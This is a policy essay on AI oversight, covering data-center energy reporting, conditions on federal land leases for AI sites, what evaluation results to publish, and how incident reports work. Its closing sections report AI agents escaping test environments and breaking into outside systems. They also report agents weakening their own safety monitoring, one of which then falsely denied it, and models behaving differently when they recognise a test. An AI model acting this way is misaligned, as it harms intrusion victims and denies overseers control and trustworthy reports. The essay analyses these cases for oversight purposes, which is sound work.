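The total reported for a shared site also doesn't show how much each developer used. If five developers each rent a fifth of a 100 MW site, the owner reports 100 MW, but no single developer could have done more than a fifth of the computing. The owner may not know how much each tenant used, and the EU regulation lets owners collect their tenants' figures through an anonymous system.

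A developer can also split one training run between several sites. Five 20 MW sites could together do the work in the example, and none would have to report under Warner's bill. Even with reports from all five, an official would need to know that the same developer was using them at the same time.

For these reasons, an energy report mostly helps officials decide where to ask questions. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it trained its newest model at the 100 MW site in 90 days, using 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If it had the whole site to itself and the power stayed near 100 MW, the chips could have done at least five times as much work. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as serving its users from the same site, but the regulator has a reason to ask for one. Low power use is more conclusive, because nobody could have carried out the run in the example at the site if it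 averaged 5 MW over the same period.

### What outsiders can already see

Researchers estimate the size of many data centers without help from the owners. Epoch finds sites through news reports, local permits and satellite images. Computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so Epoch's researchers count the cooling units outside a building, measure the fans and work out how much heat the equipment can remove. From that, they estimate the computers' power and the number of chips. Permits for backup generators provide another check, because owners often install enough generators to run the whole site.

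By Epoch's own analysis, 80 percent of its estimates of computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the example site, this means an estimate between about 60 and 117 MW. Some errors are much larger. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and at first estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The method does not work on Amazon's standard data centers because they have no obvious fans outside. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent.

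Official reports would therefore add little to what the public knows about the size of many of the largest sites, but more about the smaller ones that Epoch has missed. They would also show how heavily each site is used, which a photograph of its cooling equipment cannot. If a site that can draw 100 megawatts uses 36,000 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month, it ran at half power on average.

### Trade secrets, rivals and sabotage

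Companies object that energy figures are trade secrets. A rival could use monthly electricity figures to estimate how much computing a developer has and how fast it is expanding, though for many large sites it can already buy satellite images that show new construction. The figures would not reveal how to design or train a model, so publishing yearly totals would do little to help anyone misuse AI. Power contracts are more sensitive, because a competitor looking for electricity in the same area could see how much a company has secured and when its agreements expire.

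AI Now Institute's *Public Disclosure Laws* proposes that Congress declare that energy and water figures from data center applications are not trade secrets. The EU regulation treats everything about an individual site as confidential. Kristina Irion, a professor of information law, told Schmidt and Joyner that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. Case-by-case review would suit power contracts, but for yearly energy and water totals it would mostly cause delay, since nearly every company could make the same weak claim to confidentiality.

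A more serious objection is that someone might use the reports to plan an attack on a data center. But an attacker usually learns little from a site's address that isn't already available. Google lists its own locations, and several directories compile others from permits and news articles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Hostile governments can also look for sites with their own satellites. The U.S. government already publishes monthly data on power plants, which are at least as tempting a target.

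Publishing details of backup power calls for more caution. Warner's bill would make public each site's generator capacity and the amount of fuel stored there, which a saboteur could use to work out how many hours the site would keep running after losing grid power. Permits often reveal the generators already, but the fuel supply is harder to find out. The fire department needs to know how much fuel is on the site, but it can get that figure without it being made public.

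Governments can reduce these risks in three ways. The first is to delay publication, which makes the figures less useful to a rival tracking a current expansion. Warner's bill delays the figures for officials as well as the public, which is a mistake if officials want to notice a training run while it is happening. A regulator could instead receive the figures every month and publish them a year later.

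Publishing only combined totals protects individual owners, but it removes most of the oversight value. A town can't learn from a national total how much water its data center uses, and a regulator can't use it to decide which site to inspect. Totals may also fail to keep the figures secret. If a state has only two data centers, each owner can subtract its own use from the total and learn the other's. The EU regulation partly guards against this by requiring that at least three sites have reported before an average for a type or size of data center is published.

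The third way is to collect the sensitive details in a separate confidential filing. California's Assembly Bill 1577, as introduced in January 2026, would have data centers report to the state's energy commission every month, and the public would get anonymized totals once a year. Local agencies would also receive a proposed site's figures when its developer applied for a permit, so they could plan for its water and power needs.

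The California bill would keep even each site's energy totals confidential, which seems unnecessary for large data centers. It would be better to publish each site's yearly energy and water use and file the rest confidentially with the agency, including fuel supplies, chip counts, tenants' names and any second-by-second power readings. The agency would need good computer security, because anyone who stole that filing could learn which developer was training a model, where, and how long the site could run without the grid.

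## What can governments ask to see in return for land and power?

Energy figures can show where a developer may be training a powerful model, but not what the model can do. To learn that before release, officials have to test the model or rely on what the company tells them. Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed in January 2025, six days before leaving office, offered companies federal land for data centers if they agreed to government testing of the models there and protected the weights from theft. The government would receive the information but have no duty to publish it. President Trump revoked the order that July, before the Energy Department had invited any bids, so the department never applied the terms to a developer.

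### The terms of the Biden order

The order *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) required the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each. Companies would compete to build "frontier" data centers there, where a developer could train a model about as good as the best then available, or better. The winners would own what they built. They would pay market rent and the costs of environmental reviews and new power lines, and they would buy enough new clean electricity to match their use hour by hour. The government was therefore offering sites to build on without discounting the land or power.

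The order called for applicants to describe, before any were selected, the training they intended to do at the site and their proposed security measures, including rules on who could enter. Officials would have known in advance that a company planned to train a frontier model there, which they could not have learned from data on its electricity use.

The lease would require the company to meet technical standards for protecting the site and its contents, including model weights. The standards would cover computer networks, buildings and suppliers, since a thief might break in over the internet, bribe a guard or tamper with a chip before delivery. The AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the Commerce Department, would help choose existing standards and write new ones for frontier training. The requirement would also cover weights produced by work at the site, so a company couldn't avoid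 it by moving the files to another building.

Weight security is a duty to guard information rather than disclose it, but private testing is much less useful unless the weights are secure. If a developer trains safeguards into a model after a bad test result, someone who steals the weights can undo those safeguards.

The owner or operator of the data center would sign a memorandum of understanding with the institute for joint research and evaluations to assess national-security and other significant risks. The requirement would cover any model that a company developed, acquired, modified, ran or stored at the site. A developer that trained a model on private land in Texas would still have to accept testing if it later ran the model on federal land.

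The testing term did not specify how long before release the testers would get a model, or whether they could examine anything beyond its answers. It gave the institute no power to delay a release after a bad result. It also bound the building's owner or operator, which is often not the developer. If an investment firm owned the site and rented it to OpenAI, the firm could promise testing only by writing the same duty into OpenAI's lease.

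Companies would also have to report who had invested in the data center or the models running there, and exclude any investor whom the departments considered a security risk. A foreign government with a large stake in a developer might use that stake to get information about a model, or even a copy of it. A list of investors helps officials notice this risk and is almost useless to someone planning an attack.

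Another term called for regular assessments of how models developed at the site could affect national security. It also required companies, where appropriate, to let the government use these models for national-security work at market rates or better. This gave the government access as a customer. An intelligence agency using a model to analyze documents, for instance, might discover a dangerous capability, but only by accident.

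The Secretaries of Defense and Energy had some discretion over all these terms, because they had to include a term only where it was consistent with their legal powers and with national security or the public interest. A secretary who disliked the testing term could probably have found a reason to weaken it.

One of the criteria for choosing the winners could have undermined the security standards. The departments would consider an applicant's plans for "commercializing or otherwise deploying" its intellectual property, including model weights. A company can do this by selling access to a model on its own servers, but the wording did not rule out credit for a promise to publish the weights. In that case, the lease would have protected the weights from spies only until the company published them. A future order could avoid this by giving credit only for hosted access, or by making any credit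 for publication depend on the test results.

### The sites after the revocation

President Trump's Executive Order 14318 revoked the Biden order. The White House still offers federal land under the new order, but the order contains no terms on testing models or securing weights.

In April 2025, the Energy Department asked companies to comment on 16 possible sites. In July it chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah in Kentucky. It invited bids for all four between early September and the end of October, according to Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*. The law firm doubted that every developer would find the lease terms commercially acceptable, even without a duty to disclose facts about models.

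The Department of Energy offered land at Idaho National Laboratory but no funding, according to *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025). It wanted rent mainly in cash, but applicants could propose to pay partly in kind and could discuss supplying computing resources. A company could therefore have offered computing time for government safety tests as part of its rent. The operating period would last at least ten years, so if a lease omits testing, officials may have to wait a long time for another chance to add it.

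The invitation for Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), sets out general lease terms that mostly resemble those of an ordinary industrial lease. Officials may enter the property at reasonable times, must approve any sublease, and may end the lease under conditions that the lease will define. A right of entry does little to help officials oversee AI, because an inspector can't test the model running on the servers just by walking through the building and counting them.

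The power over subleases could be more useful. The department could refuse to approve a developer as a subtenant unless it accepted testing and secured its weights. However, a developer that only rents computing time from the site's owner might not need a sublease, so the lease would have to cover these customers as well.

The Oak Ridge document also excludes "entities of concern" and calls for transparency about foreign connections, so the Biden order's concern with foreign money continues in some form even though the order was revoked. The published list of requirements is not exhaustive, and the final leases could include terms on testing or model weights, but the department's announcements of its selections mention none.

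For Paducah, the Department of Energy chose Brookfield, an investment firm, to build and run a 1.8-gigawatt data center campus, and the energy company NextEra to build its power supply. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and gives 2031 as the expected end of construction. At Savannah River, the engineering contractor Amentum won the right to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data center. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that runs the site, said any agreement would depend on "safety and security evaluations." NNSA (2026) also lists permits and other federal approvals but does not mention AI models.

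The department turned down the Oak Ridge proposals in August 2026, at least for now, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. It planned to concentrate on Paducah and on Portsmouth, an Ohio site where it had announced a similar project in March. It had expected to announce its choice for Idaho in December 2025, but ABC News' July 2026 account of the department's projects, *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center*, does not mention one.

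These sites could matter a great deal for AI oversight. A 1.8-gigawatt campus could run about 900,000 chips, on the same assumptions as the earlier 100 MW example. If one developer used the whole campus for a single training run, the run would pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in just over three days.

Neither Brookfield nor Amentum is known for developing AI models, and neither announcement names the developers that will use the sites. The Biden order's testing term would have been weakest in this situation. A better lease would bar the owner from serving any frontier developer that had not signed its own testing agreement with the government. A spokesman told Pounds in August that the department was still working to complete and sign the leases for Paducah and Portsmouth, so officials could still have asked for such a term then.

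### Faster permits in return for better security

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed a different bargain while the Biden order was still in force. The government would set up "Special Compute Zones", where companies could quickly build AI computing clusters that draw at least 5 gigawatts. It would speed up permits and help finance new power plants. In return, the companies would protect their technology well enough to stop the most sophisticated attackers, such as hackers working for the Chinese government.

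IFP bases its argument on a market failure. A developer that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't, while much of the harm from a stolen model falls on other people. Training a powerful model is expensive, but a thief can run the finished model quite cheaply.

Suppose strong security would cost a developer $500 million and reduce the chance of a theft from 20 percent to 5 percent. A theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $10 billion. The developer's expected saving is 15 percent of $2 billion, or $300 million, so it would lose $200 million by paying for the security. For society as a whole, the expected saving is $1.8 billion, far more than the cost. If the government offers a permit worth more than $200 million to the developer, on condition that it buys the security, the developer gains by accepting.

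These numbers are invented, but faster permits can be worth that much. IFP put the cost of building a data center in 2024 at about $45,000 for each Nvidia H100 chip and assumed that the chips last four years. A site with 50,000 chips therefore loses about $560 million of its value a year. If the chips are ready and a permit arrives six months sooner, the owner saves about $280 million. At IFP's electricity price of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a 100 MW site at full power for a year costs only about $79 million. A careful company wouldn't buy chips before it had power for them, but if the permit came six months later, it would still lose six months of income from the site.

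This makes speed a stronger incentive than cheap electricity, and IFP criticized the Biden order for offering too little of it. The order opened up federal land but lacked a full plan for faster permits and did nothing about the shortage of gas turbines. It also required clean power, which IFP thought would disadvantage companies building in the United States, since gas plants would have to supply much of the electricity in the near term. IFP also thought the security requirements the order set in return were too weak to stop the best-equipped attackers.

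President Trump's order partly addressed the complaints about permits and gas by shortening environmental reviews and making gas turbines eligible for support. But it dropped the security terms that IFP wanted to strengthen. Companies now get more from the government than the Biden order offered, with fewer conditions.

IFP lists several existing standards that a zone could require, including the highest level of the Defense Department's security certification for contractors and the government's strictest rules for cloud computing services that handle unclassified data. It concedes that these would not be enough, because they weren't designed to protect AI data centers from foreign intelligence agencies. It therefore wants the government to help directly by screening staff who handle sensitive equipment, tracking deliveries, and sending in a "red team", a group that attacks a system with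 permission to find its weaknesses.

Government help with red-teaming and background checks would require a company to disclose a good deal. A red team learns where the company keeps its weights and how someone could get at them, and background checks reveal which employees have access. This is very useful for oversight, because the company can fix each weakness before an enemy finds it. But a list of unrepaired weaknesses is one of the most useful documents a thief could steal. The red team should give its full findings to the company, and officials could record only whether the company has made the repairs.

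IFP cites precedents for the security conditions in federal subsidies for chip factories and in the 2009 federal grants for modernizing the electricity grid, which required every recipient to have a cybersecurity plan. These show that agencies can attach security terms to infrastructure funding. They are weaker evidence that the terms work against foreign intelligence agencies, because a company can write a plan and still be unable to stop a skilled attacker.

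IFP's listed commitments also concern theft more than the model's capabilities. A developer could guard its weights perfectly and still sell access to a model that helps customers make weapons. The zones would be much more useful for safety if they combined IFP's security standards with a firmer version of the Biden order's testing term.

The AI Now Institute opposes fast-tracked permits for data centers. Environmental reviews give residents information about a project and some chance to challenge it. IFP suggests using national-security rules to keep some of these assessments secret, which it notes would make it harder for opponents to sue. Residents would then learn less about a data center's gas turbines, even as the company told the government more about its security. An agency could instead require the security disclosures, set deadlines for its own decisions, and still publish the environmental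 review, leaving out only details such as the position of guards and network cables. That might save less time, since lawsuits cause part of the delay.

### Access without a lease

The conditions in a land lease bind only the developers that use the land. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The framework can apply to a model wherever the developer trained it, which is an advantage over any condition attached to a site.

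The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so a developer can formally refuse, but refusing may be risky. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. This looks a lot like licensing, as the title of Lawfare's article suggests.

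Little is known about how the framework operates, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Outsiders can't judge whether the tests are good or know what result would lead officials to object. A lease is weaker in some respects, but both parties know what they have agreed to, and a later official can't easily add new demands partway through.

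The time limit could also be a problem. Thirty days may be enough to discover that a model can help someone break into a power grid, but the developer then has to fix the problem and the testers have to check the fix. If "up to 30 days" turns out to mean a week, there may be no time for either. Testing should start earlier, on versions that the developer is still training, followed by a shorter check of the finished model.

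Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed tying federal contracts to safety reviews. Officials can withhold a contract just as they can withhold land or power, though a purchase is not quite public support, since the government gets something for its money. Contracts have an advantage over land because the seller of an AI model is often its developer, so there is no landlord between the developer and the government.

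The review would need to cover more than the version the government buys. Otherwise, a developer could submit a cautious version for government use and sell a more dangerous one to everyone else. The government could require reviews of all the company's frontier models before release, but this would make the contract less attractive. A developer that earns $50 million a year from the government and $20 billion from other customers may give up the government contract to avoid the reviews.

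### Who tests, and for whom

Private testing can prevent harm before release and, as in the earlier grid example, gives few additional people the means to misuse a model. But its value depends heavily on the testers' skill. They can miss a dangerous capability if they ask the wrong questions or have too little time, and the developer usually knows much more than they do about how to get the best performance from its model. A weak test may be worse than none if the company can advertise that the government found nothing wrong. The lease could require the developer to lend the testers engineers and computing time, but the testers should still design the tests, because the company could leave out questions that might reveal problems.

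They also need to be independent of the company and of officials who want the project to succeed. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in the Paducah announcement that the government was using its land to ensure that the country "wins the AI race". An official with that goal has little reason to welcome a test that delays a major tenant's next model. The Biden order partly addressed this by giving the leases to the Defense and Energy Departments and the testing to Commerce. But all three answer to the president, and a president ended the arrangement with one signature. Congress could make the testing duty more durable by writing it into law.

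Whoever holds the test results also needs good security. Suppose ten developers each send a report to a separate reviewer, and each reviewer has a 2 percent chance of a breach in a given year. On average, 0.2 reports leak per year, usually one at a time. If all ten reports go to a single agency with the same 2 percent chance, the average is the same, but one successful attack exposes all ten. The collection would also attract better attackers, so the chance of a breach would probably rise above 2 percent. The agency can reduce the damage by leaving working attack instructions on the developers' servers and keeping only its conclusions.

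Sending results only to the government also relies on officials to use them for protection. An intelligence agency that learns a model is good at finding secret flaws in software may prefer to exploit those flaws rather than have them fixed. The Biden order combined both interests in one term, which asked companies to assess the security implications of their models and to make the models available for military and intelligence work. A lease could require the testers to send their main findings to a congressional committee too, so that someone outside the executive branch would know if officials had ignored a danger or kept it secret for their own use.

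## Which test results and incident reports should be published?

When only officials see a test result, the public can't tell whether they acted on it. Most of the danger in publishing a full evaluation report comes from the test questions and the transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and did. A developer can withhold these and still publish enough for outsiders to judge much of its work.

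### The layers of an evaluation report

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. Experts write 100 problems of the kind that come up in a laboratory, and the developer promises to add safeguards if the model solves at least 50. The model solves 44. A full report on this imaginary test would have six layers:

| Layer | Use for oversight | What a harmful actor could learn |
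|---|---|---|
| What the developer tested | Shows which dangers it checked and which it skipped | Almost nothing, if the description is broad |
| The threshold (50) | Lets outsiders hold the developer to its promise | Almost nothing |
| The result (44) | Allows comparison with the threshold and with other models | Which model is most worth trying |
| The method | Shows whether the test was hard and fair | Sometimes, how to get more out of the model |
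| The questions | Let experts judge whether the test measures real danger | Which steps experts think matter most |
| The transcripts | Show how the model succeeded or failed | Possibly, working instructions |

Someone who reads that the model solved 44 problems out of 100 hasn't learned how to solve any of them. They would still need to use the model, and the developer can refuse the request or close the account. A published answer is useful even without the model. The questions are less dangerous than the answers, but they show where amateurs tend to get stuck. Publishing the questions also spoils the test, because later models may learn them in training. U.S. government advisers once proposed a similar division for research papers on bird flu, publishing the findings but withholding the methods.

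Publishing a very high score can do harm if anyone can download the model's weights, because attackers learn which file to get. Developers should therefore run these tests before they release any weights, and withhold a hosted model's high score until its safeguards are working. The name of a test can also reveal a little-known way of making a weapon. In that case, the developer can publish a broad name, such as "virus production," and give officials the exact one.

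Readers need to know some of the method to interpret the score. With 100 problems, chance could move the result by about 10 points either way, so a model that scored 44 might have a true score above the threshold of 50. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time will solve it at least once in ten tries about 40 percent of the time, and an attacker can try ten times. The developer can publish the number of problems and attempts, the time allowed and the tools the model had, but should withhold the exact prompts or extra training that got the model to stop refusing.

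### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and what thresholds it uses. In its model reports, it must summarize its risk assessment results and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. These requirements cover the first three layers in outline, but the developer chooses the tests, and a summary can be very short.

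The law lets developers redact these documents to protect trade secrets, computer security, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The exception for trade secrets is the main weakness, as it is for energy figures.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and allows redactions for similar reasons. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's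 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

In Europe, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs gives the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model that poses a systemic risk. It must publish a summary only as far as outsiders need one to assess or reduce those risks, and it may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Commission has been able to fine developers under the AI Act since August 2, 2026.

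No equivalent federal law is in force. The proposed AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026 shares its name with a 2023 bill by Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo. The 2023 bill would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to write rules on what developers publish about their training data, their models' limitations and their evaluation results. Such rules could set a standard format so that outsiders could compare companies' results.

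A disclosure condition that only repeated these laws would add little for the largest developers. It could add more by specifying which layers they must publish for each test, and by covering smaller developers that receive public computing time but earn less than $500 million a year. The threat of losing a tax exemption worth tens of millions of dollars a year would also deter a company more than New York's fine.

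### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a good test of whether public reports are enough, because the company published so much. The 186-page report covers the company's models as of July 15. Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low" for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

The report also contains facts that are embarrassing to Anthropic. Over eleven months, the company ran 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it changed a previous risk rating after finding it, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report also describes AI agents that ran unmonitored with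 access to sensitive resources, a disclosure that the blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists among those Anthropic was not required to make.

Three staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, then reviewed the internal version of the chapter on misalignment, which contained examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

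A risk that is low because a model's capabilities are limited will stay low only until the next big improvement in capabilities. There is more reason to expect it to stay low if good safeguards are the cause. Someone who reads only the rating can't tell which reason applies, or how long the risk is likely to stay low.

The withheld examples made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic withheld details of the weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and training data, according to ai.rud.is. That concern was serious, because a person could use such details to avoid detection, and so could a future model trained on them. But anyone who relied on the public report would have overestimated the monitoring. METR corrected that impression in one sentence, without publishing any examples.

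Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication, but did neither. After hearing the company's comments, the reviewers clarified some wording and improved part of their methodology, but they didn't change their conclusions. Still, if companies can veto reviews, the public may see mostly favorable ones.

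METR got much closer to the evidence in a second project, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, conducted about fifteen employee interviews and examined internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

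This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a reasonable worry about some of the material. For example, a rival could learn where to look from an account of which research bottlenecks Anthropic had overcome.

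The risk of helping competitors is a weaker reason for being vague about the overall speedup. Anthropic acknowledged in its public report that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was accurate but hid how close the estimate was to two. Publishing "about 1.97, and possibly more than 2" would have given competitors no method to copy.

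Companies tie their safety measures to thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A disclosure condition should therefore require developers to publish the estimate and its range whenever a result comes near a threshold.

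### Models used only inside companies

Most reporting duties begin when a developer releases a model, but a developer may use a model in its own research for months before that, or never release it at all. Anthropic's report covered one such model, which the company called Model 2 and had no plans to sell. Testing only released models would have missed Model 2, which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, its strongest model available outside the company at the time.

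A model used inside the company that built it can do damage that a customer's chatbot usually can't, because it may have access to the company's training systems and weights. If it is misaligned, it could tamper with safety research or the data used to train the next model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing rules address such models without specifying what developers should disclose. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. The European code asks companies to describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models. The public sees neither the Californian summaries nor the full European reports.

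Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures about a model's capabilities, its uses, its safeguards and the company's internal rules. Some would be easy to publish, such as whether a company lets its models work for minutes or for days without human direction, and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. If models work for days and experts check only a tenth of the changes, a mistake could spread widely before anyone noticed.

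Other items are more sensitive, such as the share of computing power that a company devotes to internal models. This figure would help outsiders judge how fast the company is automating its research, but it might also reveal that a large new model was on the way, and rivals might speed up in response. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving regulators such figures in confidence and publishing a rounded or delayed version. They also propose that companies report test scores after every major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that is sooner. METR (2026) similarly prefers regular assessments of a whole company to one report per release.

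Details of safeguards need the most protection, since they tell an attacker what to avoid. Outsiders can look for flaws in safeguards and publish only that they found them. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and discovered several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, did a similar exercise at OpenAI and also found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. A condition of public support could require the company to let the testers return and check the fixes.

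### What incident reports have taught outsiders

Incident reports describe actual model behavior, which evaluations can only help predict. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases, according to McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*.

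Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet, and found three in which Claude had broken into other organizations' systems. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set up the test environment incorrectly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search missed some transcripts, which the company found only when it collected records in August for an outside investigation by METR. Those transcripts revealed a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

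Anthropic's explanation changed as well. It told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as resulting from the faulty setup, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked that letter back, according to a critic's list in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a security failure but also two alignment problems: Claude had reasoned its way to convenient conclusions, and it had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. A company's first account of an incident deserves some suspicion, even if everyone involved is honest. Reports should separate what the model did from the company's theory of why, so that outsiders can propose a different one.

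OpenAI has published more cases than Anthropic. By mid-October it had described 19 in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that in two later cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI's admission that it had no satisfying explanation was useful because other researchers now know which problem needs work. Around the time of these disclosures, in August, OpenAI also said it would slow its development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

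Some of OpenAI's reports came too late. One of its agents broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The victim of a break-in needs to know at once, to fix the security flaw and check what the intruder took. The public can wait until the flaw is fixed, and a report published before then would show other attackers where to attack.

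State law would probably not have fixed this. SB 53 mainly defines critical safety incidents as cases involving death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in that hurts nobody would usually fall outside the definition, however much it reveals about the model. A disclosure condition could cover any case where a model gains unauthorized access or interferes with its own monitoring, whether or not anyone is harmed.

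Companies should not be ranked by the number of incidents they report. A company that has published 19 cases may simply have looked harder than one that has published none, and a condition that penalized high counts would discourage companies from looking. Each report should therefore describe the search as well as its results. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 47,000, but a fourth incident was in transcripts that the first search did not cover. If the company had published only the count of three, outsiders could not have known that the search was incomplete.

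### How reports can mislead

A developer can produce a reassuring report by choosing which tests to report. In the virus example, suppose the model would solve 52 percent of such problems on average, slightly above the 50 percent threshold. By chance, it would still score below 50 on about 31 percent of tests. If the developer runs three equally good versions of the test, it has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one score below 50. It could then publish only that score and truthfully say that the model passed. To prevent this, the condition can require the developer to register its tests with the agency in advance and publish every score, including scores from tests it later decides were flawed.

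Tests can also be too easy. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and still couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. If a developer reports that no test revealed a dangerous ability, readers need to know whether the tests were hard enough to reveal one.

When tests stop being useful, companies turn to less rigorous evidence. According to METR's updated review, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that its model could not automate research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary, a sizable error in so small a group. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anyone who read the summary without the individual answers would have missed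 the mistake.

When companies redact too freely, readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a password or bad news. METR's agreement with Anthropic partly addresses this by allowing METR to say whether the company removed anything and whether METR's own conclusions depended on the missing material. A condition could also require companies to publish a short entry for each redaction, giving the type of information and the reason, and have an outside reviewer confirm that the reason is true. For example, the entry "Removed: three methods for avoiding the monitor, to prevent their use" would explain the redaction to readers while giving attackers very little help.

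The hardest problem is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. METR (2026) considered this in an earlier review of Anthropic's evidence, and Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A developer can therefore honestly publish a good score for a model that behaves well only when tested.

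More openness about the score would not help, and publishing the questions could help later models recognize the test. Evidence from ordinary use is more informative, because the model has less reason to think it is being tested. Developers could compare a model's behavior in tests with logs of its real work and publish the difference. In the incidents at Anthropic, Claude attacked real systems after the company had told it that they were part of a simulation, which suggests that models can also mistake real work for a test.

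### Outside reviewers and a public verdict

The usual proposal for these failures is to let outside reviewers see everything and publish their verdict. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk from AI agents used inside the four companies. The report states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it says otherwise, so readers did not have to rely on each company's account of what was missing.

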